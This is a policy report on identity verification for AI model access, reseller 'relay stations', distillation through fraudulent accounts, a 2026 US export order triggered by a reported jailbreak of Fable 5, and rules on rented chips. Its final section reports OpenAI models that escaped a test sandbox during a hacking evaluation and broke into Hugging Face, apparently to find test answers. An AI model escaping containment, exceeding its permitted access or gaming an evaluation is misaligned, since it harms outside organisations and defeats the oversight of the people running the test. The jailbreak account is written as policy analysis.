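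To verify their identity, a person photographs a physical government document, such as a passport, and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify several may lose access. This makes it harder for one person to control hundreds of accounts.

An organisation that fails the identity check can keep the access it already had. The check therefore controls access only to certain models and features, and many customers may never encounter it. A bank, by contrast, normally can't open an account for someone who refuses to identify themselves.

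### What Anthropic checks, and whether it reaches the API

Anthropic began asking some users for identification in April 2026. It uses an outside company, Persona, to collect a photo of a physical ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases": when someone wants certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, and for other safety or legal reasons. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic has not said what share of users will face a check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

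Whether these checks cover the API matters because a program can send requests far faster than a person can type them. The privacy policy that formalised the checks in July 2026 covers consumer accounts on the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. The blog post *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026) reports that the changes don't apply to corporate clients or API users.

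Most likely, some API customers go through an identity check and many don't. Anthropic's help page includes the verification procedure for organisations and makes no exception for the API. API customers who want fewer restrictions on security work also have to supply details for verification.

### Access to the strongest cyber capabilities

A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief exploit it. The request may look the same in both cases, so AI companies have started to consider who is asking.

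At first, Anthropic itself chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model to a group that included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, for defensive work only, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). In June it added 150 organisations in 15 countries, in industries such as power and healthcare, for a total of about 200 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). A company can vet 200 organisations one by one, but it would be harder to vet many thousands of security professionals that way.

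OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also take applications for access. Members of OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, get fewer refusals from the software that screens requests, though OpenAI still blocks requests that could support real-world harm, according to SecurityBrief UK. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a more permissive model for a smaller group (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*). That group faces stricter verification and more control over its accounts (Help Net Security, *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows*).

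Individuals who use OpenAI's most permissive cyber models must turn on extra account security. Organisations can instead attest that their staff sign in with a method that resists phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into revealing a password. These conditions matter because a thief who takes over a verified account also gets its permissions.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access. According to Anthropic, organisations that use the API or the Enterprise plan can apply for any level, while independent researchers and customers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans can apply only for Defense Access. Applicants describe their security work and attest that they have the security controls their chosen level requires. An organisation applies once and its administrators decide which staff may use the access, so Anthropic relies on them to choose well.

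The programme has also required customers to let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic says that API customers whose agreements normally bar it from keeping any data can set up a separate workspace for the security work. Without stored records, the company would have little to examine if it later suspected a verified customer of misuse.

In these programmes, the identity check can determine which safeguards apply to a user of the same model. According to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Claude Mythos 5.1 is identical to the publicly available Fable 5.1 except that it has looser safeguards for vetted users. This gives honest professionals a good reason to identify themselves even though no law requires it, but it also makes a verified account more valuable to a criminal.

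### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models, a form of distillation. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

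The average is only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Some accounts must have been much more active than others, but the average suggests that checking accounts one at a time would miss much of the activity. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, many of which sent similar requests, shared payment methods or had synchronized activity. Information from other companies confirmed some of Anthropic's conclusions.

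Banning individual accounts achieved little because the networks running them replaced them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic responded by improving detection, sharing information with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and tightening verification for the kinds of account the networks had exploited most often.

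These are Anthropic's own figures, and outsiders can't check them without its internal records. Anthropic competes with the three companies it accused, and it used the disclosure to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. The count includes only the accounts Anthropic found, so the true number could be higher.

Anthropic published the figures two months before its ID checks began in April 2026, so they show the problem the checks had to address, not whether the checks work. A fair test would count fraudulent accounts by the same method before and after the checks began, though a lower count could also mean that the networks had become better at hiding.

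Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave later evidence of illicit access in a November 2026 blog post on attacks with AI agents, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency linked the attackers' lower costs to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The quoted warning doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used illegal resellers, so it doesn't show how many attacks a better identity check would have made harder.

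### Why resellers break the chain

Suppose a reseller opens an account with a genuine passport and sells access to 500 people. The AI company has correctly identified and screened only the reseller. When it monitors the account, it sees all 500 people's requests mixed together, and one dangerous user's requests may be a small share of them. If the company reports the account, it can name only the reseller. Closing the account also cuts off the other 499 people, and the dangerous user can look for another reseller.

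Reselling access to AI models is a large business in China, where people call the services "relay stations". *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026) describes servers that hide users' identities from American AI companies. The scale is uncertain because the article's headline gives 80,000 servers, while its summary gives more than 10,800. The trade was still going on five months after Anthropic's ID checks began.

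Many customers of relay stations may just want a convenient service. In its June 2026 notice in Science and Technology Daily, *“AI中转站”，风险要防范*, China's Ministry of State Security said relay stations give users many Chinese and foreign models through one connection, often below the official price and with Chinese payment methods. It said some also let users get around the model companies' restrictions.

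The ministry's main concern was the risk to users. Relay stations receive everything their customers type, and some have sold this data to other AI companies for training. Some charge for an advanced model but secretly supply a weaker one, and others hide software that steals passwords or gives criminals control of a customer's device. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) also reports that the ministry was worried about privacy and illicit data trading. The American companies and the ministry both have reasons to object to relay stations, though the ministry advised people to choose authorised platforms rather than avoid relays altogether.

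Some resale of model access is legitimate. Cloud companies sell access to other companies' models under contract, and thousands of ordinary apps send their users' requests to a model through an API. Banks have a similar arrangement called correspondent banking, in which one bank handles payments for another bank's customers. The first bank can't interview all those customers, so it has to investigate the second bank, including how well it checks them.

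An AI company could ask something similar of its authorised resellers. Each reseller would identify its users and attach a different code to each user's requests. The AI company could then spot one person's suspicious behaviour and have that person cut off without affecting other users. The reseller would keep the names and reveal one only in response to a lawful demand. Such contracts would not stop resellers that operate in secret, but they would make legitimate resellers easier to tell apart from secret ones.

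### A Chinese case against an API intermediary

In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China published ten enforcement cases. The last concerned a Jiangsu company that ran two websites as API relay stations, which connected to several large models and offered conversation and question-answering services, according to Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026).

The company's offence was failing to carry out a required security assessment. The local regulator ordered it to correct this, issued a warning and demanded strict treatment of those responsible. In its notice, the regulator did not mention a fine or accuse the company of failing to identify its customers or of breaking a foreign AI company's terms.

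The regulator's stated concern was "content security", meaning the risk from what the service might produce. A reseller could complete the assessment without knowing who its customers are, so the case isn't an example of an enforced identity check.

But the case shows that a regulator can act directly against an intermediary. In *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, HexCode (2026) advises companies that they can't leave every legal duty to the model's developer, though not every product that uses an API will need an assessment. A law on identity checks could similarly put the duty on whoever deals with the user.

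### What a 95% check does to a million accounts

Suppose an AI company has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people who intend serious harm. Its check catches 95% of them and wrongly rejects 1% of honest users:

```
bad accounts stopped       1,000 × 0.95     =    950
bad accounts missed        1,000 × 0.05     =     50
honest users turned away   999,000 × 0.01   =  9,990
```

The check stops nearly all the bad accounts, but 91% of the people it rejects are honest because honest users outnumber bad ones 999 to 1. The 50 bad accounts it misses may also be a bigger problem than they appear if one belongs to a reseller.

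Checking fewer people can make a larger share of rejections correct. Suppose only 20,000 accounts ask for the most powerful cyber tools, including 400 of the bad ones. The same check now stops 380 bad accounts and turns away 196 honest users, so about two-thirds of its rejections are correct. The other 600 bad accounts keep their ordinary access, so the company has to control them with the safeguards that apply to everyone.

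Appeals can also restore access for honest users who were wrongly rejected. If all 10,940 people rejected in the first example appeal, and reviewers reinstate 90% of the honest ones and mistakenly reinstate 5% of the others, the number of honest users shut out falls from 9,990 to 999. The number of bad accounts with access rises from 50 to about 98. At 15 minutes per case, the reviews take about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work, which a large AI company can afford.

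The 95% figure also applies to a single attempt. Someone who could keep trying with new false identities, each with an independent 5% chance of success, would have a 64% chance of getting in within 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64). At that rate, a network that wanted 24,000 accounts would need about 480,000 attempts. Identity checks therefore do more to hinder mass fraud than to stop one patient person. A company could sensibly let an honest user retake a blurry photo several times but respond quickly when one person or device presents several identities.

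### People the checks shut out

Some honest users will fail a check for reasons they can't fix. OpenAI accepts documents only from countries on its list. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts digital IDs, even government-issued ones. A sole trader may have no business registration number.

Technical faults exclude people too. *[Help] "Organization could not be verified"* is a post on OpenAI's developer forum by a customer who wanted to use the o3 model. The customer tried a passport, a driving licence and a national ID card without success. The error was an expired session, so the documents may have been fine. OpenAI doesn't override results manually or explain individual decisions, though some applicants can retry or appeal. Anthropic allows several attempts and has a form for asking staff to look at the problem.

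The companies can argue that rejection does less harm than it would at a bank. A person without a bank account may struggle to receive wages, while a developer who fails OpenAI's check keeps the access they already had. This argument is fair as long as the restricted models are a small part of what people need, but it weakens if companies put each new model behind a check or employers start to expect staff to use those models.

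Exclusion can also make the checks less effective. Relay stations attract customers partly by offering models those customers can't get officially. Honest people who turn to these resellers help fund a service where dangerous users can hide among them.

### Privacy and stolen documents

An AI company may know more intimate details about its users than a bank learns from their spending, including their illnesses, their marriages and articles they are afraid to publish. Once it has checked a user's passport, it may be able to link these details to their legal name. Someone who fears their government or employer might reasonably decide not to ask the model a sensitive question.

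Anthropic has tried to limit the privacy risks of identity verification. Persona, its verification provider, holds the images. Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems. It promises not to train models on verification data, and to share the data beyond its fraud-prevention partners only when the law requires it.

According to the blog post on Anthropic's July changes, the company no longer requires a formal subpoena and may give the police personal information and conversations if it believes in good faith that it should. If so, the police could obtain a user's conversations more easily than the user's passport photo.

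Identity data collected for verification can also be stolen. Victims can't change their face as they would a password, and replacing a passport takes time and money. Persona makes a template of the user's facial geometry, which counts as biometric data, according to Gadget Review. ID Tech Wire reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about concentrating identity data with a few vendors. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. Users had submitted the photos in appeals over their ages, which shows that an appeals process that protects honest users can also create a store of documents worth stealing.

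The best protection is to keep less data. After a successful check, the verifier could delete the images and give the AI company only a code confirming that the customer is a real person who isn't on a sanctions list and has no other account. But investigators would then have less evidence if the customer later turned out to be dangerous, which is why banks generally have to keep identity records for years. A law requiring AI companies to run checks would have to specify how long they keep the results, because otherwise cautious companies might keep everything.

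### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. People can download it and run it without an account, so no company sees their requests or can close their access. The NCSC's warning suggests that running open models is already a practical alternative for attackers, since it mentioned them alongside illegal resellers.

Supporters of identity checks can answer that the best restricted models are more capable than downloadable ones. If so, keeping a new capability from attackers for even a few months gives defenders time to find and repair flaws first. Anthropic gave companies that maintain critical software early access for this reason. By August it was preparing to extend access to its most capable class of model to more vetted defenders, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

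The argument for stricter checks is strong only for attacks that need the best available model. The NCSC found that the recent attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. For attacks like these, stricter checks at a few AI companies would probably achieve less than getting organisations to install security updates.

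## What happens when a government orders customer checks that do not yet exist

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, apparently without Anthropic having built a nationality check.

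In November the same department issued a rule on who may rent large numbers of AI chips abroad. That rule also depends on customer checks, but these look at who owns large business customers. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong protections against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer protections and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

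The executive order that set up voluntary government testing of new models was then a week old and explicitly avoided a licensing system, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes.

Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg saw a copy, and NewsTimes (2026) carried its report. Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was formally a licence requirement, but it worked as a ban until Commerce granted a licence.

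The order took effect immediately. Anthropic announced the shutdown that night, and Kahn (2026) reported it in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* at 12:25 am, about seven hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence. Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

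### Why Anthropic could not comply in part

Anthropic says it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. It had begun asking for identification two months earlier, but only in a few situations, so most users had never shown any.

Many of the documents would not have shown whether a customer counted as foreign anyway. A driving licence doesn't normally prove citizenship. Even a passport can be misleading, because US export regulations don't treat lawful permanent residents as foreign. Two engineers in Texas might both show Indian passports, but the one with a green card could still have used Fable 5, while the one on a temporary work visa could not.

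Blocking foreign internet addresses would have been much quicker, but it would have missed foreign nationals inside the United States and cut off Americans travelling abroad. Anthropic would also have needed thousands of companies that use its API to check their own users' nationality, and would have had to trust the results.

It might have been possible to keep a few organisations connected. Some American defence contractors already record which employees count as US persons, because other export rules restrict what foreign staff may see. But someone would have had to collect and check those records on a Friday night under threat of prosecution. It is therefore fairer to say that this was not possible in the time allowed than that it was impossible. Anthropic's position at the time was similar. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports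 that the company said blocking only foreign persons was not technically feasible on short notice.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

### What a nationality check would have changed

A reliable check would have satisfied the order, because the order restricted only foreign nationals. It would have prevented some of the damage, but much would have remained. Suppose Fable 5 had 100 million users, of whom 30 million were American citizens or permanent residents. A perfect check would have kept the model running for those 30 million and cut off the other 70 million.

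A realistic check makes mistakes. If it wrongly passed 1% of the foreign users, 700,000 people would still have had access without a licence. If it also wrongly rejected 2% of the Americans, 600,000 people would have lost access they were entitled to. The published extracts of Lutnick's letter do not specify an acceptable error rate, so a cautious company might have shut everything down even with a fairly good check.

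The check would also have done little about the danger that reportedly prompted the order, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, because such a technique works regardless of the user's nationality. A foreign intelligence service could also have used an American's account or bought access through the kind of reseller that already hides users from AI companies.

### How dangerous was the model?

The government's case rested on a "jailbreak", a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. An unnamed official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

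Anthropic later identified the source of the report as researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected on several grounds:

- The technique was narrow. It worked for one kind of task and did not unlock the model's hacking abilities in general.
- Other models could do the same things. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models it tried could reproduce the exploit code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5.
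- The government had given only verbal evidence, and its letter contained no details of the security concern.
- No company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow failure justified a recall, Anthropic argued, no leading developer could release a new model.

The second objection is the most serious, because restricting one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another. But the tests were Anthropic's own, and the company had a lot to lose from the order.

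The government has published much less, so outsiders can't compare its assessment with Anthropic's. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, was responsible for the assessment work. He also confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the order, and said none had to.

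The shutdown also hurt people who were trying to prevent attacks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred executives in cybersecurity and technology, including some from Google and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the ban. They said it had taken the best models away from defenders with no real risk to justify it.

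Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, argued that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic had said that the original Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. That helps explain why officials were alarmed, but it doesn't show that Fable 5, with its extra safeguards, was equally dangerous.

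### What ended the order

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June. His second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

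This arrangement was much easier to carry out because Anthropic no longer had to know each person's nationality, only whether an organisation was on the list. A list suited a model with a small number of approved users, but it would work poorly for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Anthropic's remedy for Fable 5 was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says that the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

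Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick confirmed the change on X and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

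The order required a check on users, but it ended because of these promises and a change to the model's safeguards. This suggests that officials mainly worried about what the model could do for anyone, and restricted it by nationality because export law gave them power over foreigners. It's also possible that they always meant the restriction to last only while they investigated.

Anthropic's account points to another missing tool, an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, the company has started to draft a scale based on four questions:

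1. How much more can the user do than with existing tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does the technique help with?
3. How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
4. How easily can someone learn the technique?

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would probably score low on the first question of such a scale. The government could dispute that score, but both sides would at least be judging the technique by the same criteria. The scale would still need a rule that connects scores to consequences, and so far Anthropic has proposed using it only to guide companies' own responses.

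The episode gave the voluntary testing scheme more force. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. On the day of the second letter, another developer released its newest models only to partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. The threat of a sudden order makes the voluntary scheme much closer to a rule than it appears on paper, though companies have no written criteria for what would trigger such an order.

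### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but the firm knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

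A more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a prompt. The regulations treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in Ohio, the release may count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that using a model fits this definition. A user receives answers but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS has said that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that letting foreigners use software over the internet isn't an export if they can't obtain the software itself.

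Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation. If a foreign laboratory can extract much of a model's ability from its answers, access begins to resemble a transfer of the technology. The essay counters that someone can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, since distillation may be a much more practical way to copy a model than reverse engineering is to copy a program.

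Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that lawmakers believe the bureau lacks that power now. But lawmakers may only want to remove doubt about a power the bureau already has, so the bill is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions.

On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. The last question matters for any emergency order, because a company needs to know the conditions for lifting the order before it can work towards them.

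On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the court may have little reason to decide whether it was lawful. If the court does not rule, the next company to receive such a letter will face the same legal uncertainty.

### Earlier plans to identify people who rent chips

The bureau's old opinions had created a gap in the controls on AI chips. A Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could rent one in another country and use it over the internet. Researchers and officials had proposed customer checks to close this gap well before the June order.

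In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to verify their customers, report high-risk ones and keep records. They argued that controlling rented access is more precise than controlling chip sales. A provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut it off at any time, whereas a chip that has left the country is hard to retrieve.

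Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold, so a student renting a few chips would be exempt. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed. They also wanted the government to build the staff and expertise to run the scheme, design it with industry, and persuade other countries to adopt similar rules so that customers could not avoid the checks by renting abroad.

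In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule with some of the same features. It would have required American cloud providers to establish whether each customer was foreign and verify the identity of those who were. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, identify the people who ultimately owned a foreign customer, and make sure their foreign resellers ran checks too. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

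The comment period ended in April 2024, and no final rule seems to have appeared. The reporting duty was based on President Biden's order on AI, which was later revoked. But the identity checks were based on an older order, from January 2021, so the revocation alone doesn't explain why they stalled.

If the rule had taken effect, cloud providers would have had about two years of practice by June 2026 in telling foreign customers from American ones. The rule would not have solved Anthropic's problem, because it was written for companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and Anthropic's users were buying answers from a model.

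### The rule of November 2026

BIS addressed rented chips again in an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment ends and can change afterward. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

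Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The most important of these countries is China, which here includes Hong Kong.

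The licence therefore applies to the chip, so BIS does not have to argue that renting out computing power is an export. That argument was the weak point of the June order. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the rule as materially narrowing the bureau's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

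Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a later change of use can also trigger the requirement. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia lawfully imports chips for a local bank and then rents them to a Chinese company. If the rental takes it over the threshold, the data centre needs a licence, even if its current operator had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

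The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. It also adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this licence requirement if the supplier meets reporting conditions.

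The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the main restriction as applying to overseas data centres, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside it. The abandoned 2024 plan would at least have required an identity check for that customer.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 units?

Computing power counts as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). This is a measure of a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the size of the numbers it works with:

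```
TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number
```

The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 chip has a published peak of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, not counting a shortcut that skips zeros. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, which are half as long but which the chip processes twice as fast. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so this figure fits a January 2026 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000.

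The threshold in H100 chips is then

```
12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips
```

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year. A chip twice as fast halves the number of chips to about 380.

That is a small cluster by the standards of leading AI companies. Running at 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, it would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26. The rule will therefore cover customers who are far from training a frontier model, including some who only run finished models for their users.

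Linked data centres count together towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes them as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator provides a Chinese customer with 400 H100s at each of two separate sites, it supplies about 6.3 million units at each, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.6 million and the licence requirement applies.

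It is less clear whether different customers' chips should be counted together. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power provided to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, while Wiley refers to "an entity". Three unrelated Chinese customers with 300 chips each would exceed the threshold only if their chips were combined. A careful operator should combine them until BIS clarifies the point.

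### What an operator has to find out

BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. In practice, an operator needs several kinds of information, and its own equipment can supply only some of them:

| What the operator needs to know | Where to look | Can its systems verify the answer? |
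|---|---|---|
| Where the customer has its headquarters | Company registers, accounts, contracts | No |
| Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters | Ownership records, often in several countries | No |
| Who else owns or controls the customer | Shareholder records and agreements | No |
| How much computing power the customer can use | Allocation and billing logs | Yes |
| Which sites work together | Network and scheduling records | Mostly, for the operator's own sites |
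| Whether the customer is running a recommender system | The customer's description, patterns of use | Partly |
| Whether the customer passes access to someone else | Contracts, audits, unusual traffic | Rarely |

Operators can already measure how much computing power each customer uses. They have to know which chips a customer is using to send a bill, and multiplying the number of chips by their total processing performance (TPP) takes seconds. An inspector could compare those records with the number of chips in the building and the electricity they consume.

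Ownership is harder to verify. Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 chips. Its registered owner is a holding company on an island that doesn't publish shareholders' names, and a firm in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The customer's passwords, payments and network traffic might all point to Singapore. The operator has to ask for documents at each level of ownership, and a dishonest customer can forge one or put the shares in a friend's name.

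How much of this uncertainty the operator can accept depends on how the rule defines "knowledge". Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and an official can infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts. An operator that asked proper questions and received a convincing forgery is in a better position than one that never asked. In June, Anthropic had no comparable assurance that a reasonable effort would be enough.

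The rule's checks are also more practical because they involve far fewer customers. A data centre may have a few dozen customers that rent hundreds of chips each, and it usually negotiates with them for weeks. If a customer pays $13 million a year, spending $5,000 to investigate its owners is a minor expense. Checking 100 million Fable users would have cost $200 million, even at $2 each.

A customer's ownership can change after the contract begins. An operator that checks a customer once, in January, won't notice if a Chinese group buys it in June. The operator could require the customer to report any change of ownership, though a customer that wants to hide the sale can ignore this requirement. The operator could also repeat the search every few months.

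A customer can also split its business between operators. If it rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies, each company supplies about 11 million units, which is below the threshold. In total, the customer has 2,100 chips and about 33 million units. A single training run across all three would be slower than on one large cluster, but the customer could easily run three smaller projects. Each operator's logs would be accurate but would cover only its own share. The reports to government that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 could reveal the total, as similar reports can for payments spread across several banks.

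## What an enforcement body needs in order to act

An enforcement body needs to find out what companies are doing and understand what it finds. It also needs access to the AI systems, penalties that deter violations, independence from the companies, and to last long enough to finish a case. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having all of these, but it seems to have only asked questions in its first four months with full powers. In California, no lawsuit, settlement or penalty under SB 53 has become public since the law took effect in January 2026.

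An incident in the summer of 2026 tested both. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models escaped their closed test environment through an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack.

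### Information

Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to the company's own test. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned what had happened from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident to California. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's list, most of the law's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Dangerously deceptive behaviour counts only outside an evaluation. The hack injured nobody and began in an evaluation. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) said the incident "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether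 anyone was complying with SB 53.

The fault here is in the rule. A duty to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, whether or not anyone was hurt, would have covered both the hack and the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta that Mission Local describes.

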